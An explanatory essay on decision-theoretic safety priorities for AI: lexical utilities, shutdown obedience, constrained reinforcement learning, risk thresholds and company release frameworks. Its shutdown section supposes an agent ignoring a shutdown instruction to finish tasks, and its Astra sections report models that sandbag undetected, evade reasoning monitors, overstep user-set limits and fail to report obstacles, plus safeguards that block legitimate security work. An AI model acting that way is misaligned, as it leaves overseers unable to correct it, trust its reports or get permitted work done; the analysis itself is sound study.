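An AI agent usually makes many decisions in a row. Researchers often model this as a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent's current state and its action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Shakerinava and colleagues extend their result to such processes by adding one more axiom, that past events do not change preferences about the future unless they end the process. If an event *e* comes before a series of events *τ*, and *e* does not end the process, the utility of the whole is

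*( u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ) )*

where *r(e)* is the reward from the event and *γ(e)* says how much later rewards count. On average, 1 + *u₁* is the probability that the rest of the series stays safe. A reward of 10 before a series with a 10 per cent chance of disaster therefore counts as 9, since a disaster cancels the rewards the agent has already earned.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with these preferences never needs to act at random, because one fixed choice of action for each state is best wherever the agent starts, as with ordinary rewards. The work is purely mathematical, and they concede that lexical priorities suit only objectives that people cannot trade off, which may be uncommon in practice.

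### Obeying an instruction to shut down

Benavoli and colleagues argue that an instruction to shut down needs absolute priority. They want an agent that stops on instruction, does nothing to prevent or cause the instruction, and otherwise does its job well. Engineers could give it a fixed bonus for obeying, but the bonus would have to exceed whatever the agent could gain by carrying on. If each task is worth up to 1 and the bonus is 10, an agent with eleven tasks left may do better by ignoring the instruction, and no finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus a good result equals infinity plus a bad one, so the agent could not distinguish good work from bad. An agent with a two-part utility avoids both problems because it compares actions on obedience first and considers task results only when the actions are equally obedient.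 Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this works partly because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. If "do not kill" had absolute priority instead, a robot might refuse to drive out for coffee, since every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident.

### Training systems to follow an order of priorities

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error to collect rewards. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extends it to several rewards in order of priority. In one of the paper's two families of algorithms, the agent estimates how much of each reward every action will bring in the long run. It keeps the actions that come within a small tolerance of the best on safety, the first reward, then chooses among them by the next reward. In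 the other family, training raises the second reward while penalising any fall in the first below the level already reached.

The tolerance applies to each decision, so losses can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most *τ*/(1 − *γ*), where *τ* is the tolerance and *γ* is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With *γ* at 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a long-run loss of up to 1. The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly, including dangerous ones, so they do not cover safety during training. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points to methods such as masking, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so that safety can have priority even while the agent is learning.

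Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms in three simulations. On a grid with unsafe squares, the safest algorithm collected no reward. In a simulation of a car crossing a busy junction, every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing "gracefully". That seems generous, since a car that can't learn to avoid crashes should probably not be learning to reach its destination more often. A fixed limit on collisions would at least have shown that none of the algorithms drove safely enough.

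Engineers sometimes try to give safety absolute priority by adding the rewards together with a very large weight on safety. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a less important task can still outweigh safety if its rewards are large enough. They instead give every forbidden action a score of minus infinity and every permitted action its ordinary score on the least important task. This combines everything into one score, but only because the agent treats all permitted actions as equally safe. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which presents a later algorithm for strict priorities, also argues that extreme weights do not guarantee strict priority.

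*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. The method learns only from recorded data, because experiments with real machinery can cause damage. It first reduces the expected amount of unsafe behaviour, then raises the reward while applying a penalty that grows as long as unsafe behaviour exceeds a set limit. LexiSafe stayed within the limit on all 12 simulated robot tasks. Its average reward, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best known result, was 0.79 on one group of tasks and 0.61 on the other.

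FISOR, a rival method, also stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks and had a lower safety cost than LexiSafe on each, but its average rewards were only 0.46 and 0.40. If safety had strict priority, FISOR would rank above LexiSafe on every task. Yang and colleagues rank LexiSafe higher because they disregard differences in cost below the limit. Despite LexiSafe's name, its results mostly show the advantages of a limit on risk over strict priority.

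They also trained a simulated driver with two safety costs, crashes and speeding. Whichever cost they put first, training reduced that one first and then the other. They compared this with weighted sums in which crashes counted 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 times as much as speeding, and none of these weights reliably kept the costs within their limits. With a crash weight of 5,000, a driver that maximised the weighted sum should hardly ever crash if the task allows it. The failure therefore probably reflects the difficulty of learning from extreme weights more than a problem with using weighted scores to state preferences.

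### The trouble with tiny risks

Suppose the company could also choose a release D, which is identical to C except that its expected misuse safety is one billionth higher and its benefit is 0. On the example's scale, one billionth of misuse safety represents eight cents of damage a year. If misuse safety has absolute priority, D ranks above C, so the company would give up all of C's benefit to prevent eight cents of expected damage a year.

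A real company can always release nothing, which is much like option D. If theft is ignored, an unreleased model scores 1.0 on misuse safety in both states, so it beats C whenever *p* is above 0. C won earlier only because withholding the model wasn't an option. Reasonable estimates of the damage can also differ tenfold, so a difference of eight cents would decide the choice without being evidence of which option is safer.

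Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with lexical priorities risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when outcomes are uncertain. The company faces all three problems. If the priority covers only certain harms, it never applies, because nobody is certain that a release will lead to an attack. If it covers every chance of harm, it could prevent the company from ever releasing anything. If it covers only chances above some threshold, two releases can each be acceptable alone but unacceptable together.

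Not everyone accepts that this is fatal. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses them to express the case for precaution against severe environmental harm in decision-theoretic terms. In practice, the company would have to make the priority less than absolute.

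The company could allow some *slack*, meaning a loss of safety too small to matter. With a slack of 0.11, it keeps every release within 0.11 of the best on misuse safety and picks the one with the most benefit. At *p* = 0.2, B is 0.10 behind C, so B stays on the list and the company picks it. B remains the choice up to *p* = 0.24. Just above that, the company must switch to C, and benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.3 because of a change in *p* too small to measure.

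Slack also makes the choice depend on which releases are available. At *p* = 0.05, expected misuse safety is 0.855 for A, 0.9325 for B and 0.995 for C. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B and B beats C, because each gap is within the slack and the less safe release has more benefit. But C beats A, because the gap between them, 0.14, exceeds the slack. With all three available, the company chooses B. If C became impossible, it would switch to A, which is less safe than B.

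Another way to soften the priority is to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose the company treats any *p* below 1 per cent as 0. C then ties with withholding the model on misuse safety and is better on benefit, so the company chooses C. If *p* is 1.1 per cent, there is no tie, and the company withholds the model. The same rule produces Huemer's paradox about pairs. Two unrelated models that each have a 0.6 per cent chance of being easy to misuse would both pass if judged separately. But the chance that at least one is easy to misuse is about 1.2 per cent, so a company that judged them together would withhold both. It could avoid this by always adding up the risk from a year's releases, but it would then need a reason for choosing a year instead of a month or a decade.

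The company could also put any gain in safety first only while misuse safety is below a threshold of 0.85, and let benefit decide from 0.85 upwards. At *p* = 0.28, B scores 0.852 and wins. At *p* = 0.29, it scores 0.8485 and loses to C, although the shortfall is equivalent to only $120,000 of expected damage a year.

These jumps may be worth accepting. Speed limits have them too, and people who would never agree on a trade-off rate can sometimes agree on a threshold. But a threshold gives an executive who wants a particular release a strong motive to skew any estimate that falls just on the wrong side of it.

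### Limits and the prices they imply

A *constraint* sets a minimum on one criterion and lets the company maximize another. Safety above the minimum gets no extra credit. Suppose the company requires expected misuse safety of at least 0.85 and then wants as much benefit as possible. A meets the requirement up to a *p* of about 0.056. B meets it up to about 0.286 and fails at 0.30, where its expected safety is 0.845. If at least one release passes, the constraint gives the same choice as the threshold rule above. If none passes, the constraint forbids them all, whereas the threshold rule still selects the safest. The next section covers the limits that companies and regulators actually set.

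At *p* = 0.30, the company doesn't have to move everybody to C. If damage and benefit are proportional to the number of users, it needs to move only 4 per cent of users from B to C:

*0.96 × 0.845 + 0.04 × 0.97 = 0.85*

Benefit is then 0.78 instead of 0.30, and no other mixture of the three releases does better. If the company raised the minimum for misuse safety from 0.85 to 0.86, it would have to move 12 per cent of users, and benefit would fall to 0.74. Economists call the benefit lost per unit increase in the minimum the *shadow price* of the constraint. Here it is 0.04 / 0.01, or 4 units of benefit per unit of misuse safety.

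The constraint's shadow price can serve as the weight in a weighted score. If the company added benefit to 4 times misuse safety, B and C would both score 4.18 and A would score 3.52. The company would then be indifferent among all mixtures of B and C, and the constraint would determine which mixture it uses.

Many algorithms for constrained learning search for this number. They raise the penalty on harm when the system exceeds the limit and lower it when harm is below the limit. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes Safe-RLHF, a method for training language models, this way. One model scores answers for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, and training maximises helpfulness under a constraint on harmfulness.

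Mixtures also show that constraints give up more of expected utility theory than lexical priority does. At *p* = 0.30, the company prefers C to B because B fails the misuse safety constraint. Now suppose half the users get no access in either case, which scores 1.0 on misuse safety and 0 on benefit. Giving B to the other half yields average misuse safety of 0.9225 and benefit of 0.4, while giving them C yields 0.985 and 0.15. Both plans meet the constraint, so the company now prefers the plan with B. Mixing both options with the same alternative has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that because of this violation, agents under constraints may need to act at random and may need different rules for different starting points, unlike agents with lexical priorities.

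A constraint that affects the choice therefore implies a price at the margin, even if the company has never agreed to one. The price also varies with *p* while the minimum stays at 0.85:

| *p* | Best plan | Benefit | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | everyone on A | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 62% on A, 38% on B | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| 0.20 | 19% on A, 81% on B | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| 0.30 | 96% on B, 4% on C | 0.78 | 4 |

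A director with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 would give up only about 1.7 units of benefit for one unit of misuse safety. At *p* = 0.30, that director would think the last step gives up too much benefit, even after counting the better privacy under C.

People who defend constraints can answer that the rate at which a company gives up benefit for safety depends on its available options, not its values. A builder who must keep passers-by safe doesn't value their safety at whatever scaffolding costs that month. The table supports this answer, since the rate rises from 1.25 to 4 although the company's values have not changed. The rate also applies only at the margin, so a company that gives up 4 units of benefit for the last unit of safety has not agreed to trade away a large amount of safety at that rate. And if the minimum expresses a duty to the people who might be attacked, the company has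 no right to trade away their safety at all. Defenders can also make the practical argument that outsiders can check a published limit more easily than a weight that managers may adjust under commercial pressure.

An economist would reply that somebody still chose 0.85 over 0.84 or 0.86, and that using the same minimum for every product can be as wasteful as the inconsistent privacy decisions in the last section. Suppose two equally large products have shadow prices of 4 and 1.25. Lowering the minimum by 0.01 on the first and raising it by 0.01 on the second would keep total misuse safety the same and raise total benefit by 0.0275. As with privacy, a uniform minimum is wasteful only if losses on the two products can be added together, and a duty to each group of people at risk is a good reason to think they can't be.

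The defenders are right that a shadow price doesn't reveal the company's values, but the company should still calculate it, because a high price is a reason to reconsider the minimum or look for better options. In the example, suppose engineers improved B's safeguards, raising its misuse safety score from 0.6 to 0.62 in the case where misuse proves easy. At *p* = 0.30, B would then reach 0.851, nobody would have to move to C, and the shadow price would fall from 4 to about 0.9.

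## Risk thresholds and approval by several parties

The last section used an invented minimum of 0.85 for misuse safety. A real company has to decide what its limit measures, how strict to make it, and whose agreement it needs before a release.

A *risk threshold* is a stated level of risk above which an activity is considered unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that no AI system may raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* instead describes something a system can do, such as help an amateur obtain a biological weapon. Once a system can do it, the company must add safeguards before going ahead.

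The three releases in the example use the same model, so a test of its underlying abilities gives the same result for all of them, but a risk threshold can separate them. If *p* is 0.2, a limit of $10 million a year on expected damage rules out open release (A), at $22.4 million. It allows monitored and filtered release (B), at $9.6 million, and release to vetted users (C), at $1.6 million. But the company's evidence can't distinguish a *p* of 0.2 from one of 0.25, and at 0.25 B's expected damage is $11 million, which is over the limit.

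Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first choose a risk limit, then model how the system's abilities could lead to harm, then find the level of ability at which the risk would reach the limit. Suppose the limit is $50 million of added damage a year, and the predicted damage is $30 million for a system that solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, $50 million at 60 per cent and $80 million at 80 per cent. The capability threshold is then 60 per cent. Companies that skip the first two steps may tolerate far more risk from one ability than from another. Koessler and colleagues would still let other considerations override either kind of threshold until risk estimates improve.

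### Limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues list limits that regulators have set elsewhere. They take the figures for accidents with 1,000 deaths from a survey published in 2020.

| Activity and harm | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation: a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | no more than 1 in a billion | per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plants: death of a member of the public | unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | per plant-year |
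| British transport of dangerous substances: 1,000 deaths | unacceptable at 1 in 10,000, acceptable at 1 in a million | per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: 1,000 deaths | unacceptable at 1 in a billion, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | per year |

Risk limits can't be compared by their numbers alone, because their units may differ. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour looks 100,000 times as strict as one in 10,000, but an airline that flies 2 million hours a year at that limit would have such a failure about once in 500 years. The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths also differ by a factor of 100,000, even though both are annual. Part of that gap may come from what each limit covers, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole transport network.

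An AI company would have to settle the same questions of scope. A period of 12 months suits business planning, but a group that uses AI to develop a biological weapon may need several years. The threshold probably has to cover the whole world. Koessler and colleagues also want limits on added risk to be stated in absolute amounts, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

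A limit on average harm can allow a use of AI that makes rare disasters more likely. In the earlier simulation, AI raised average damage from $100 million to $180 million a year and the chance of damage above $1 billion from 0 to 2.5 per cent. A $200 million limit on average damage would allow this increase, but adding a 1 per cent limit on the chance of damage above $1 billion would rule it out. Regulators usually set several such limits for deaths, one for each size of accident.

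### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries use two risk thresholds. Above the upper one, the activity may not go ahead. Below the lower one, the operator does not have to do anything more. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. This test began with Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

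Suppose the company sets the two thresholds at $20 million and $2 million of expected damage a year. A is ruled out, C needs no further work, and B falls in between. A better filter for B would cost $3 million a year and prevent $1 million of damage. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company must buy it unless three to one counts as gross disproportion. The term itself doesn't specify a ratio. Critics say ALARP is vague and leads to excessive caution and lost innovation. Supporters value the constant pressure to keep improving.

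Under ALARP, the company must still compare safety with other things. Moving everyone from B to C would prevent another $8 million of damage but lower benefit from 0.8 to 0.3. Whether that loss is grossly disproportionate depends on how much the benefit is worth in money. The company needs to make this comparison only in the middle range of risk, and the comparison is weighted towards safety.

### Three ways to set the level

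Some regulators look at *revealed preferences*, meaning the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. But drivers choose that risk and benefit from the journey, whereas a small firm attacked by criminals using an AI system may never have used the system or had a say in its release.

Others look at comparable industries. The American nuclear regulator, for example, compared nuclear power with coal, the main alternative for generating electricity. Most regulators seem to have simply copied limits from elsewhere, which may explain why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Limits for large accidents vary so widely that a company could find a precedent for almost any level it wanted.

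The third way is cost-benefit analysis, which few regulators have done systematically. Shipping regulators, an exception, estimated aviation's revenue per death it causes, as a measure of its benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Under such a rule, a company that doubled its revenue would be allowed to cause twice as many expected deaths. Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI contributes, since basic scientific discoveries may earn the company little.

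Koessler and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis may nevertheless be necessary, because AI may offer benefits that no other industry can match. Such an analysis requires judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and whether it is worse to block a safe system or release a dangerous one. Companies already make these judgements whenever they release a system, but Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers.

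A company can split a risk estimate among people who cannot see how their part affects the decision, to stop executives from skewing the estimate to get under a limit. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much AI helps with coming up with the idea and with obtaining, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. This makes it harder for one person to skew the total, though the company still chooses the assessors unless a regulator does.

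### The European code and company frameworks

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires companies that sign it to state how they decide whether a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) is acceptable. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, companies must apply their criteria with a safety margin. The margin allows for the model improving after testing, tests missing some of its abilities, and people getting around safeguards. With a limit of $10 million and a margin of 20 per cent, expected damage would have to be below $8 million, so B, at $9.6 million, would fail. The company must also explain in a report on the model why it is going ahead. If the risk remains too high, it should add safeguards, halt the release or recall the model.

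Ziosi and colleagues find that companies mostly use capability thresholds and often leave out the safety margin. When a model reaches a threshold, Meta may decide to withhold it or stop developing it, while Anthropic and OpenAI require specific safeguards. OpenAI has separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for *self-improvement*, a system's ability to help build better AI systems. An internal OpenAI group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on deployment.

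Companies generally judge each risk against its own threshold, and either do not combine the risks or do not explain how they combine them. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with an engineering principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an operator may accept one added risk if it reduces others by at least as much. The company frameworks include no such rule, so a model that is much safer than necessary in biology is not allowed any extra risk in cybersecurity.

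### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI's decisions on its Astra models in late 2026 show how separate bars work in practice. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level for cybersecurity. It strengthened its safeguards before it was sure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level on September 1. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

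- find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI could still release a model that reached this threshold. It delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development, added monitoring and trained the model to resist attempts to get around its rules. In tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but at first limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defence against attacks.

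OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. But its *monitorability* was lower, meaning that its reasoning and actions gave monitors less reliable evidence of misbehaviour. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. Astra therefore does not Pareto-dominate Sol, and the overview gives no rate at which better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring. Fewer flags are also less reassuring from a model that is better at avoiding them.

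OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Jain said the model did not meet the standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what it had done. Its greater persistence did not make up for either failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later cited this decision as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards.

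Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. It was again at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it was the first model OpenAI had released to the public at the High level for self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains that OpenAI tightened the cyber restrictions, which made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The new model also failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to tell users about obstacles it had met. OpenAI said it was investigating why.

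Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra even though that model's reporting was worse than GPT-6 Astra's. A fixed threshold could explain both decisions if 6.1's reporting was much worse than 6.2's. Alternatively, OpenAI may have relaxed the threshold or given more weight to the benefits. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart only if the company published a numerical threshold and each model's result.

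### Many acceptable risks at once

Several risks from one model can each pass a limit but fail it together, as the last section showed for two models. Ten independent risks of 0.9 per cent a year would each pass a limit of 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 8.6 per cent. A company could also get a large risk approved by describing it as several small ones.

Regulators of American rocket launches faced a similar problem. They once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the old ones. A launch with 80 in a million from debris and 10 from each of the others would fail the old rule but pass the new one. The single limit caps the total risk and lets operators trade one hazard for another at a rate of one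 to one.

That exchange is reasonable because a death from debris is as bad as a death from toxic gas. A single limit on deaths and lost privacy would need a trade-off rate that people may reject. An AI company could still add up the harms that share a unit, such as deaths from biological and cyber attacks, and keep separate limits for the rest. Having separate limits doesn't justify never calculating a total where one makes sense. Under the European code, signatories are asked to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk alone, but it is up to them to explain how they decide.

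### Bars that move with rivals

Many companies judge a model by its marginal risk, but they use different baselines, including their own earlier models and their rivals' current ones. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It notes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new worrying alignment properties. This comparison is sensible evidence if the judgement about Fable 5 was right.

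Comparing each release only with the one before can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each release is allowed to increase risk by 5 per cent, 20 releases can raise it to about 2.65 times its original level, even though every release passes. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. A company can guard against it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before general-purpose AI.

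Measuring a model's risk relative to rivals' models creates a further problem. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. The first one released adds $80 million of damage a year, and the second adds nothing because criminals already have what they need. If each company expects the other to release, each calculates its own marginal risk as zero, so both release and the $80 million of damage occurs. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take into account the systems they expect rivals to release, every company could act recklessly because it expects the others to.

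A company can fairly argue that holding back a system achieves little when attackers can already use a rival system that is equally good and no better protected. The argument is much weaker when a rival might release such a system next month, since the rival may be waiting to see what the company does. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

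Shared limits could let companies set their risk thresholds without guessing what others will do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common limits on capability that could rise as trust in safety techniques grows. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed a limit. OpenAI says that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

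The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI suggests basing the criteria for crossing the first limit on how well people can monitor a model, but its own models have recently been getting harder to monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

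### Finding a mixture that everyone accepts

So far we have assumed that one company or regulator sets the risk thresholds. Often several parties with different standards must approve a release, such as a safety team, a legal department and a group of customers. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find a release that all of them accept when each will only say yes or no to a proposed release.

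Their method can propose a *lottery*, which gives each option a probability. A company might send 90 per cent of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10 per cent to a safer one. Each party scores every option from 0 to 1 and accepts a lottery if its average score reaches the party's bar. The scores need not be comparable between parties. In the main example, three parties judge three options:

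| Party | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Bar | Average under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option passes, because parties 2 and 3 reject option 1, party 3 rejects option 2, and parties 1 and 2 reject option 3. But all three parties accept a mixture that selects options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Party 1's average, for instance, is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64. No mixture of only two options passes, because each pair leaves one party below its threshold.

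The algorithm does not see the scores or the bars. It proposes a mixture and studies a party's standard in detail only if that party refuses. In this example it could go as follows:

1. Propose option 2 alone. Parties 1 and 2 accept, and party 3 refuses.
2. Ask party 3 about mixtures of an option it accepts and one it rejects, changing the shares until the answer switches. It turns out to need at least 12.5 per cent of option 3.
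3. Propose 87.5 per cent of option 2 and 12.5 per cent of option 3. Party 1 now refuses, with an average of 0.55.
4. Question party 1 in the same way. It needs at least as much of option 1 as of option 3.
5. Propose 12.5 per cent of option 1, 75 per cent of option 2 and 12.5 per cent of option 3. Everyone accepts, with averages of 0.60, 0.8375 and 0.30.

The algorithm never had to learn party 2's exact standard. A good guess about which parties will object can reduce the number of questions further, but Choo and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number must grow with the number of parties. When no mixture satisfies every party, finding one that satisfies as many as possible is a much harder problem, even if every score and bar is known.

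Sometimes no mixture satisfies every party. Suppose two parties favour different options, and each values only its favourite and requires it at least 60 per cent of the time. The shares would have to add up to at least 120 per cent. The algorithm then reports that the task is impossible, so the company should improve its options instead of looking for a compromise among them.

The method assumes that the parties report their bars honestly. If Party 2 claimed that its bar was 0.8 instead of 0.7, the last mixture above would still pass. If it claimed 0.9, no mixture would pass, and it would block a release that it actually found acceptable. Unanimity also protects only the parties that the company asks. People whom attackers might target have no veto unless somebody represents them.

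### Who gets the worst part

A party's average score can clear its bar even when most of the possible scores fall below it. Under the 0.25 / 0.60 / 0.15 mixture, the score is below the bar 15 per cent of the time for party 1, 40 per cent for party 2 and 85 per cent for party 3. Whichever option comes up, at least one party gets a score it would have rejected if that option had been proposed alone.

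Choo and colleagues justify the averages by expected utility theory. If party 3's scores are utilities, they already include how much it dislikes a bad result, and a 15 per cent chance of 1.0 can make up for an 85 per cent chance of 0.2. But Choo and colleagues also allow the scores to be safety scores or measures of risk, in which case the justification fails. A party that means "never below 0.3" would accept only option 3, which the other two parties reject.

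How the company carries out the mixture also matters. If one draw decides the release for everybody, all parties have the same chance of each option beforehand, but some must live with a result they would have refused. If the company divides its users into fixed groups, one group may always get the worst option. Suppose a release causes one expected death a year among a million people. If the risk is spread evenly, each person faces a one in a million chance of death a year. If it all falls on 10,000 of them, each faces a one in 10,000 chance, which is the upper limit for British nuclear plants. Regulators often set separate limits for individuals and for society because of cases like this. American oil and gas sites must also meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

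If the company instead picks an option at random for each request, nobody is stuck with the worst one, but attackers can try again. If 90 per cent of requests go to the riskier model, an attacker who sends the same request twice has a 99 per cent chance of reaching that model at least once.

The release example has the same weakness. Suppose a safety officer requires expected misuse safety of at least 0.85, a privacy officer requires privacy of at least 0.5 and the users' representative requires benefit of at least 0.6. With *p* at 0.2, each release fails one of these requirements. If 45 per cent of users get A and 55 per cent get C, average misuse safety is 0.863, privacy is 0.735 and benefit is 0.615, so all three accept. But attackers would sign up for the open version. If they all got it, misuse safety would fall to 0.72, the same as for A alone and below the safety officer's minimum.

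An average is therefore a reasonable test when the same people meet each option many times, the harm from any one of them is small and nobody can choose which one to get. For serious misuse, the company should apply the safety bar to each part of the mixture separately and check the risk to the most exposed group. With the bar at 0.85, A would fail, leaving only mixtures of B and C. None satisfies both other parties, because privacy of 0.5 requires at least half the users on C and benefit of 0.6 requires at least 60 per cent on B. The company would need a new option, such as a version of B with a privacy score of 0.5.

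## Putting a money value on AI harm

To apply the ALARP rule, the company still needs a money value for the benefit of a release. It also needs one for deaths to complete its damage estimates. Economists usually value both by *willingness to pay*, the most people would give up to get or avoid something.

Economists value deaths using the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million, although nobody in the group has agreed to die for that sum. American government agencies use a value of about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000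 a person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States.

With a VSL, the company can add deaths to its other damage. Suppose the expected number of deaths a year is 2 under open release (A), 0.8 under monitored and filtered release (B) and 0.1 under release to vetted users (C). With *p* at 0.2, including deaths raises expected damage from $22.4 million to $42.4 million for A, from $9.6 million to $17.6 million for B and from $1.6 million to $2.6 million for C.

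### The case for a stated price

A company that refuses to put a price on harm still implies one through its decisions, as earlier sections showed for weights and constraints. Suppose it spends $20 million a year on a safeguard that prevents one death, but rejects a filter that would prevent two deaths for $4 million. Reversing both decisions would save one more life and $16 million. The company can see this without deciding whether $10 million is the right value of a life, as long as it applies the same value to both safeguards.

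Outsiders can also check a stated money value, which they cannot do when a director says only that safety matters most. If a misuse safety score of 0 stands for $80 million of damage, then weights of 0.7 on misuse safety and 0.2 on benefit imply that the full range of benefit is worth about $23 million a year. If customers would pay $100 million for that benefit, the company has probably given it too little weight.

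### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has applied this reasoning to human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), he considered how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he estimated how much to spend on reducing that risk.

In the simpler model of the first paper, a planner decides for how many years, *T*, to run advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* that everyone dies. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors' consumption then stays at the new level forever. The planner chooses *T* to make this as large as possible:

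*e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))*

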